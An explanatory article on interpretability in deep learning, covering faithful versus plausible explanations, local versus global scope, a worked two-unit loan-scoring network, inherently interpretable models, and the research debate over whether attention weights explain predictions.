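# Interpretability in deep learning: what it means, what makes an explanation faithful, and how local and global explanations differ

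## What an explanation of a neural network is about

Interpretability in machine learning is the ability to explain or present a model in terms a person can understand. Many writers call it explainability. It matters most in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, because the people who build these networks usually cannot tell why a network produces a given output. An explanation can be anything offered as an account of those outputs, such as a sentence, a heat map over a photograph, a list of scores, or a simpler model that imitates the network. Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good. An explanation may be true of the network or only convincing, and it may cover a single prediction or the network's behaviour as a whole.

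### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers that each describe one feature of a case, such as the brightness of a pixel or the size of a loan, and produces numbers that people read as a prediction, such as that a picture shows a dog or that a borrower will repay. It computes these using small units arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network's activation at a given point is the list of numbers it holds there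 while processing one input.

A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights of a real network, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally.

Engineers can inspect every weight in a trained network and rerun every operation, but this helps them understand it less than one might expect. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines perfectly well. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the trained network, with its millions of weights,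 tells a cat from a dog. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*. A printout of all these parameters and operations would be what Gilpin and colleagues call a perfectly complete explanation, but it would be useless to a reader. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the limit of human memory at a handful of weights and doubts that anyone can really picture even a linear model with five features.

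Lillicrap and Kording argued that size is not the only thing that makes neural networks hard to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. A network that recognises everyday objects is more like a Go player, because it has to store many separate facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them) that can't be compressed into a few rules. Lillicrap and Kording thought it possible that nobody would ever meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task. Researchers have since learned a good deal about the inner workings of much larger networks, though Barez and colleagues still describe a wide gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

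The argument from compression is a good one against a short description of everything a network does, but a much weaker one against a short, true answer to a narrow question, such as why the network gave one borrower a low score. A usable explanation has to leave out nearly everything, so what it is supposed to explain matters a great deal.

### A network that scores loans

A network small enough to check by hand makes this easier to see. Suppose that a bank scores loan applications from two inputs. The first, x, is the size of the loan, from −1 (small) to 1 (large). The second, g, is 1 if the loan is secured, meaning that the bank can seize some property if the borrower defaults, and −1 if it is unsecured. Two ReLU units take in both numbers, and the output layer combines their results:

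score = 40 + 10[max(0, x + g) + max(0, −x − g)]

The bank approves any loan that scores 50 or more. Half the loans are secured, and loan sizes are spread evenly from −1 to 1 among both secured and unsecured loans.

The formula looks more complicated than it is. The second unit receives the same sum as the first with its sign reversed, so at most one of the two gives anything above zero, and together they give the distance of x + g from zero. For a secured loan, x + 1 is never negative, so that distance is 1 + x and the score is 50 + 10x. For an unsecured loan, x − 1 is never positive, the distance is 1 − x, and the score is 50 − 10x. A single expression covers both cases:

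score = 50 + 10xg

Scores therefore run from 40 to 60. The bank approves large secured loans and small unsecured ones, and it turns down small secured loans, which is an odd policy. (Training can produce odd policies, so the example is not unfair in that respect.)

A single unit could not do this, because its weighted sum gives loan size one weight, which is either positive or negative for everybody. Here, size has to count in favour of some applicants and against others. The problem is closely related to the classic example that Jurafsky and Martin work through, a logical function called XOR that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR, though a network with two hidden ReLU units can.

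One applicant asks for a large loan without security, so x = 0.8 and g = −1. The first unit receives −0.2 and outputs 0, and the second receives 0.2 and outputs 0.2. The score is 40 + 10 × 0.2 = 42, and the bank refuses the loan.

### One output, the whole function, or the steps inside

The applicant will want to know why the score was 42. This calls for a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction or for the model's behaviour close to one input. A regulator might care more about how the score depends on size and security across all borrowers. This calls for a global explanation, which accounts for the model over all its inputs. An engineer might want the steps the network takes to compute a score. In this case, the network adds size to security, multiplies the absolute value of the sum by ten, and adds 40.

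An explanation of a network's internal components can also be local or global. The refused applicant's activation of (0, 0.2) is a local fact about the inside of the network, and a global one is that the two units are never both above zero. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, treat the part of the system being explained and the scope of the explanation as separate properties. Different people want different combinations. Calderon and Reichart think a physician treating a patient is better served by a local explanation, and a scientist studying a broad phenomenon by a global one. They also used a language model to sort more than 14,000 papers, kept about 2,000 on the interpretability of language-processing systems, and found that researchers outside that field rarely used explanations of internal components.

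The inside of a real network is hard to describe even when everything in it is visible, and researchers do not agree on which parts to name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list single neurons, patterns spread across many neurons, circuits of interacting components, and the overall geometry of the activity. They recommend treating the choice among these as a hypothesis to test. They also warn that a network can contain information that plays no part in its output.

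In the loan network, for example, the first unit is above zero for secured loans and the second for unsecured ones, so an active unit shows whether the loan is secured. But the output layer gives both units the same weight and adds them, so the score doesn't depend on which one is active. The refused applicant's activation, (0, 0.2), gives a score of 42, and so does (0.2, 0), the activation for a small secured loan with x = −0.8. An investigator who could tell from the activation whether a loan was secured would be wrong to conclude that the output layer treats secured and unsecured loans differently.

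### Explaining a finished model, or building one that people can read

There are two ways to get an explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to a finished model. The simplest such method is to change an input slightly and watch the output. The refused applicant's score would have been 41 with a slightly larger loan request (x = 0.9) and 43 with x = 0.7. An analyst who tried only these changes would report that the size of the loan counted against the applicant. LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, extends this idea. As Gilpin and colleagues describe it, LIME feeds the network many altered copies of one input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The linear model approximates the network near that input.

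The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one whose own structure serves as the explanation. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give linear models and decision trees as standard examples. In a linear model, each feature's coefficient shows how strongly and in which direction that feature moves the output, at least when the features do not overlap much. The bank could replace its network with a single-branch tree that scores secured loans 50 + 10x and unsecured loans 50 − 10x. Every applicant would get the same score as before, and any clerk could read the rule.

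The tree is its own explanation, so the two always match, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Mumuni and Mumuni criticize post-hoc methods in general for this reason, though they add that readable models tend to be less accurate on complex problems. The loan problem is too small to show that loss of accuracy.

Post-hoc methods dominate in practice. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language-processing models. All 15 used methods that alter the input and track the change in the output, and one also used decision trees. Eleven said their methods were not good enough for their purposes. The sample is small, and the interviews ended in September 2024.

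### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose that the bank's staff give the refused applicant one of three explanations.

The first explanation is that the applicant's credit history is too short. Most people would accept this, since lenders do refuse people for that reason. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an algorithm that rejects a rental applicant for a similar reason, a short rental history. That algorithm does associate a longer history with success, so the explanation is correct and the applicant knows what to do about it. But the loan network has no input for credit history, so our applicant could spend five years building one, apply again for the same loan, and still score 42.

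This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces the people who read it, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The difference can matter legally for a lender, because the US credit rules that Broniatowski quotes require a creditor that denies an application to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored".

The second explanation is that large loans score lower. This is true for unsecured loans like this applicant's, where each extra 0.1 of size lowers the score by one point. The applicant could act on it, because an unsecured loan of middling size (x = 0) scores 50 and just passes. But it is false as a statement about the network. The same large loan would have scored 58 with security. If a borrower with a secured loan followed this advice and cut the request from x = 0.2 to x = −0.2, the score would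 fall from 52 to 48, and the loan would be refused instead of approved.

The third explanation is that a larger loan helps the applicant if it is secured and hurts if it is not. This holds for every applicant and, together with the fact that this loan was unsecured, explains the score of 42. It would also show the applicant two ways to improve the score, a smaller loan or some security. The reader has to remember one extra condition, which is easy here but would be a serious problem in a network that needed thousands of them. Even this explanation describes only how the score responds to the inputs. The network computes the score by adding two numbers and measuring a distance, whereas the decision tree checks whether the loan is secured and then picks a rule.

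### Two words that authors use in conflicting ways

The words "interpretability" and "explainability" do not reliably correspond to any of these distinctions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing how explanations come about, finds three positions in the literature: interpretable models are explainable by default; explainable models are interpretable by default, but not the other way round; and the words are interchangeable. Among the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, 7 of 15 said the words are interchangeable. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) consider this a misuse in their widely used survey, also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

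Authors who distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" can contradict one another. *Transparent AI* (2025) uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism and "interpretation" for an account that relates the output to what the user knows and wants. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates the terms by type of model, contrasting black boxes that need a second model or a set of importance scores to explain them with "glass-box" models that experts can understand directly. This is roughly the division between post-hoc explanation and inherent interpretability. It is simplest to treat the two words as synonyms, except where an author distinguishes them.

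## Interpretability as understanding by a person

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Most researchers cite this definition, which Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted from a dictionary entry for "interpret". By this definition, interpretability depends on the reader as well as the model, so a network that an engineer finds interpretable may not be interpretable to a loan applicant.

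Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a more rigorous way to judge interpretability than the two approaches they saw in use. Some researchers found that a system helped its users and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a family of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then searched for the best one. Neither approach gives a way to compare different kinds of model, such as one that uses only a few features and one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

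### Problems that a test score cannot settle

Not every system needs explaining. People accept machines that sort mail by postal code without an explanation, because mistakes do little harm or because years of use have shown that the machines work. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that its designers could not write down everything they cared about. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a requirement that is missing from the specification.

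Safety and fairness are the clearest examples. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so they cannot test them all. A bank may want a fair loan model, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to put into code, and a rule that protects particular groups will miss a bias that nobody anticipated. In both cases, a model can pass every test and still be unacceptable, and someone who understands how it decides might notice the problem.

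Lipton (2016) had made much the same argument a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, using a case that Caruana and colleagues had reported. Their model predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have given them less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. A high test score would not have ruled out this problem, because test data from the same source would contain the same pattern.

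This is the best case for defining interpretability by human understanding, because a doctor can supply the medical knowledge that the model's training left out. But this works only if the explanation is true, which the definition does not require. If a doctor had been wrongly told that the model treated asthma as a danger, they would have had no reason to object.

### Testing explanations on people

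Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, tests explanations with experts doing their real task. For example, researchers might give doctors a model's explanations and measure whether they diagnose patients better, with explanations written by other people as a baseline. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task, which costs less and allows larger samples. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher measures a proxy, such as the number of features a model uses, and treats a better value as a sign of a better explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this method most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy.

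They also suggested three tests that lay people can take. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different one.

The choice of test matters, as with the loan network (its score is 50 + 10xg for loan size x and security g, and 50 is a pass). In a forced choice between explanations, many people might prefer the false one, that the applicant was refused because of a short credit history. Forward simulation would quickly expose that explanation, because it doesn't help people predict what the network does with any other loan.

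Suppose instead that participants learn that large loans score lower. They predict approval for every loan below medium size and refusal for every loan above it, which is right for every unsecured loan and wrong for every secured one. A simulation test checks an explanation only on the inputs the researcher picks, so these participants would score 50%, no better than guessing, on a quiz with equal numbers of each type, but 100% on a quiz with only unsecured loans.

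Counterfactual simulation would reveal a different gap. If the same participants were asked how the refused applicant could get approval, they would correctly suggest a smaller loan but would have no reason to suggest offering security.

### One word for several properties

Lipton doubted that interpretability was a single property. Researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and Lipton found that they used the word for several ideas. The main division is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without showing how the model works.

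Transparency has three levels. The first, which Lipton calls simulatability, applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. (Other researchers use the word more loosely, for how well someone can predict a model's outputs, given the model or an explanation of it.) The second, decomposability, means that each part of the model, including every input, weight and calculation, has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but Lipton pointed out that deep networks have no such guarantee.

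A model can have one of these properties without the others. The loan network is simulatable, since a clerk can work out a score in about eight steps of arithmetic. It is hardly decomposable, because both of its units first add a loan's size to its security, a sum that means nothing to a banker. It is not algorithmically transparent either. Doubling the weights into one unit and halving the weight out of it leaves every score unchanged, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well and training has no unique solution.

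Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of features or a deep decision tree, and a compact neural network may be easier to grasp than either. A person may still be able to follow one path through a tree that is too large to understand as a whole. Linear models can also lose decomposability, because they often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of a network that works from raw inputs. Even a weight that looks meaningful can be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

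People are not transparent at any of these levels. They explain their decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton cited evidence that crediting admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" often disguises discrimination by race or gender. Researchers who optimise explanations to satisfy readers could build systems that disguise discrimination in the same way.

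The word "interpretable" is incomplete unless the writer says which property it refers to and for whom, though none of this refutes Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted much of this themselves. They expected the right explanation to vary with how much time the reader has, what the reader already knows, and how many separate ideas the explanation contains.

### The cause of a decision

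A narrower definition is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller (2017) took it from Biran and Cotton for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. This definition rules out some accounts that people might find understandable. One example is what Miller calls a justification, an argument that a decision was good, which need not describe how the system reached it. The credit-history explanation also fails this definition, because credit history did not cause the refusal.

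But a decision has many causes, and people rarely want to hear all of them. Miller found wide agreement in the research that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Suppose the refused applicant, who wanted a large unsecured loan (x = 0.8), had heard that the bank approved a smaller unsecured loan (x = −0.2, score 52). The answer would then be the size of the loan. If the applicant had instead heard that the bank approved an equally large loan with security (score 58), the answer would be the lack of security. Both answers are true, but neither helps someone who had the other comparison in mind.

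The people who build a model may not guess which comparison that is. Miller argued that those who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps lay users, and that most researchers in the field were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller also acknowledged that the explainer and the listener may want different things. If a company wants people to trust a system, a convincing explanation may serve it better than the true cause.

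### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in the philosophy of science paper *What is Interpretability?*, argue that much of the confusion about interpretability comes from treating explanation and understanding as the same thing. They say neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to any other phenomenon. Under one of those standards, an explanation is a valid deduction from general laws and particular facts. Replacing one law with a hundred that jointly imply it makes the deduction longer but no less valid. Complexity therefore makes an explanation harder to understand without invalidating it. The difficulty depends on the person, so an engineer may follow an account of a network that a radiologist cannot.

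On this view, a person interprets an explanation by producing another one that is easier to understand. The loan network's formula, with its two ReLU units, completely explains the score of 42. The formula 50 + 10xg does too, and most people would find it easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues would call replacing the first formula with the second a partial interpretation, because it gives a new explanation of the same score.

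Some philosophers would reply that a billion lines of arithmetic that nobody can follow do not explain anything. That dispute is partly about the word "explain", but either way, readers usually get a substitute for the full account. Erasmus and colleagues include approximations among their types of interpretation. Algebra guarantees that the two loan formulas agree for every applicant, but a simplified account of a large network rarely has such a guarantee, so a reader may understand it perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

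### Accuracy and relevance as separate requirements

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem by making relevance to the audience only one of three requirements. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, but the interpretations they receive should be consistent.

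An explanation can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others. The credit-history story has no descriptive accuracy, however relevant it seems to the applicant. The formula 50 + 10xg has perfect descriptive accuracy but is not relevant to an applicant who cannot read it. If large secured loans default more often than small ones, the network is wrong about borrowers, and the bank would learn nothing true about them even from a perfect, readable explanation of the network. These requirements are a clear improvement on a definition that mentions only understanding, but relevancy is still vague because Murdoch and colleagues defined it as providing insight, which is hard to measure.

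Yu, who worked on that framework, has since helped to extend it in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), which uses the three requirements as the lowest of five tiers of evidence. The next tier requires independent experts to review a method's output under controls that prevent a persuasive rationalisation from swaying them. For example, they might judge genuine results mixed with decoys, without knowing which are which. The output must then prove stable and mean the same thing to everyone involved, and the method must work on dozens of datasets. The top tier requires someone to act on the output and confirm the result in the real world.

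Sanchez and Yu graded four methods. They gave the best marks to iterative random forests, which look for features that matter in combination across many decision trees. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that a version of the method had suggested for a heart disease. They gave lower marks to a method for tracing the components of a language model that reads pathology reports. Urologists agreed that it highlighted medically relevant words, but the components it identified describe the flow of computation, not the kind of reason a urologist looks for. These grades call for some caution because Yu helped to develop all four methods and the work on iterative random forests inspired the framework.

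### Whether transparent models help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a simple model whose workings they can see. In four randomised experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the main comparison, the model had either two or eight features, and participants could either see its coefficients or see only its predictions. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

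In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The experimenters also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared.

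*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), however, reports that people who saw a transparent model of bicycle demand made smaller errors on average than people who did not, perhaps because plots of the model's features taught them something about the task. This was only a descriptive trend, so it is weak evidence against the apartment experiments. Still, it suggests that transparency may help more when it teaches people about the subject than when it adds to what they have to read.

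A more recent experiment found that people can predict some complex algorithms without being given an explanation. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practising with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher, so guessing would be right half the time. Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's criterion came readily to mind, formed a single concept, and matched their own judgement of that concept. Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest.

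The complexity of the algorithm mattered surprisingly little. People could predict a ranking based on a large language model's ratings of each post's writing quality. They did little better than chance when the algorithm counted first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone thought of pronouns. Part of the overall gap was inevitable because the researchers had added random noise to several of the harder algorithms, though not to the pronoun count.

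These results support the view that interpretability depends on the reader, and count against using a model's size as a proxy for it. Popowski and colleagues note that a specialist in free-speech law may see what US hate-speech law permits as a single idea, while it may seem a jumble to anyone else. Still, predicting a ranking is a limited kind of understanding. The participants learned nothing about how a language model arrives at its ratings. About 8% of them predicted correctly at least 80% of the time while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one, and Popowski and colleagues found that other features often correlated strongly with an algorithm's true criterion.

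### Feeling that one understands

Unlike these experiments, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how correct the explanations were. In the study, 200 people predicted whether a simulated AI would put each line chart in class A or class B. The AI's rule was that a particular peak meant A and a particular valley meant B, but every chart was full of similar bumps. A coloured highlight marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. One group saw the highlight in exactly the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Everyone had 20 practice charts with feedback, then 20 test charts without it, and then described the rule in their own words.

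| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

True explanations helped only some participants. When the highlight was perfect, participants tended either to do very well or to stay close to chance. When 70% or less of the highlight was in the right place, nobody got more than 75% of the test charts right. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

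Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with perfect highlights, 59% agreed. In the groups with the two least accurate highlights, 40% and 37% agreed, although their predictions were barely better than chance. A reader's approval therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Good predictions were not a reliable sign of understanding either. Of the 23 people with perfect highlights who got at least 16 of the 20 test charts right, nine described the wrong rule and two reported no pattern at all, though some of them may just have had trouble putting what they had learned into words.

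The experiment used an artificial task with no real network behind it. Baer and colleagues chose abstract charts so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. That makes the results cleaner, but it also means that participants had no existing beliefs to make a false explanation seem plausible. A loan applicant does have such beliefs, so the false story about credit history might be much easier to accept than a misplaced highlight on an abstract chart.

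## Models built to be interpretable

A wrong explanation can still make people feel that they understand a model. One response is to use models that people can read directly instead of writing separate explanations. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does. Rudin argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the black box everywhere, it would be equal to the black box and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell which cases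 those are has little reason to trust the explanation for any particular case.

Rudin also warned that a second model can match a black box's outputs while using different features. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS never did. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

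This argument works well against substitute models, but it does not make every post-hoc statement false. The statement that the refused loan applicant would have passed with security is true, though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. Rudin's objection to partial accounts is instead that they often omit too much to help anyone check the model.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wanted models that serve as their own explanations. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. That is the entire model, and on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. (If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, most of the forms will contain an error.)

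Rudin called it a myth that accuracy always requires a black box, at least when the features are meaningful to people, as age and prior arrests are. The evidence is weaker for photographs and text, where deep learning has its largest advantage. Interpretable models also take more expertise to build, and finding the best one can be computationally very hard. Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of the proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

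### The pneumonia model

Lipton's example of the model that rated asthma patients as low risk comes from a mid-1990s project to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. A network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

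Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They trained a model of this form:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. The model only adds up its 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms, so a doctor can look at one curve and see exactly what it contributes. The age curve is about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.62, or about 1.9, before counting pairs that involve age.

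The loan score also has this form, with a single pair term, 10xg, and no single-feature terms. It needs the pair term because size helps secured applicants and hurts unsecured ones.

The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the original project thought the pattern was probably real. It existed because doctors considered asthma a serious danger, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

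A model that suits one purpose can be dangerous for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions.

Someone can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The original project had missed both. This is good evidence for readable models, because people could find the problem with chest pain without suspecting it first.

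The additive model lost little accuracy by being readable. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the better of two complex methods and 0.843 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they may have been slightly more accurate than the additive model.

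The approach becomes harder to use as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a similar model of hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms, far too many to read, and illustrated it with the top six terms for each of three patients. The curves also don't identify causes. A doctor still has to work out why asthma seems protective, and a curve's shape can depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton made the same point about linear weights.

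### Attention as a built-in explanation

A readable part of a model may not explain the model's outputs, even if the designer calls it an explanation. Researchers have argued about this most in the case of attention, a mechanism that language networks use to mix information from different words.

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were standard before today's transformers. Such a network produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. Attention gives each hidden state h a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted average:

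α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Attention weights are part of the model's computation, so a heat map of them seems to show which words mattered without relying on a second model that could be wrong.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using tasks such as classifying film reviews and medical records. They reasoned that if the weights do explain predictions, words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

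For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks for recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processed each word separately.

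Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, leaving the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found them. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste", but moving that attention to "was" gave the same prediction. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them provide most of the evidence.

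These results probably occur because a recurrent network's hidden states mix information from the whole text. The state for "was" may also contain the negative sentiment of "waste". If two hidden states express the same sentiment equally strongly, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same average sentiment as 0.1 and 0.9, so the weight on a position does not measure how much the word there matters.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison of rankings but disputed the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Even if other weights gave the same prediction, the original ones might still be one valid explanation among several.

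Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore tried to train complete networks that copied the original's predictions while attending to different words, and they succeeded. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, while the original scored 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But on most datasets, networks with very different attention matched the original's predictions less closely than the earlier experiment had suggested.

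They also found that some of the datasets were poor tests. When they made all the attention weights equal, F1 on two news datasets fell by less than 0.01. Attention hardly affected performance on those datasets, so it could not explain much.

In their last test, they checked whether the learned weights contained useful information. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, then compared the results with those from equal weights and from the weights of the networks trained to attend differently.

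| Task | Equal weights | Original network's weights | Weights trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The numbers are F1 scores. The original weights were clearly better than the alternatives except on the anaemia records, where the trained weights had stayed closer to the originals. The original weights seem to pick out words that matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words, because a different network made the predictions in this test.

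The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, doubted even its practical value. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures, tested whether it improved people's trust and reliance, and concluded that it could not serve as an explanation. (Trust is a poor test of faithfulness, though.)

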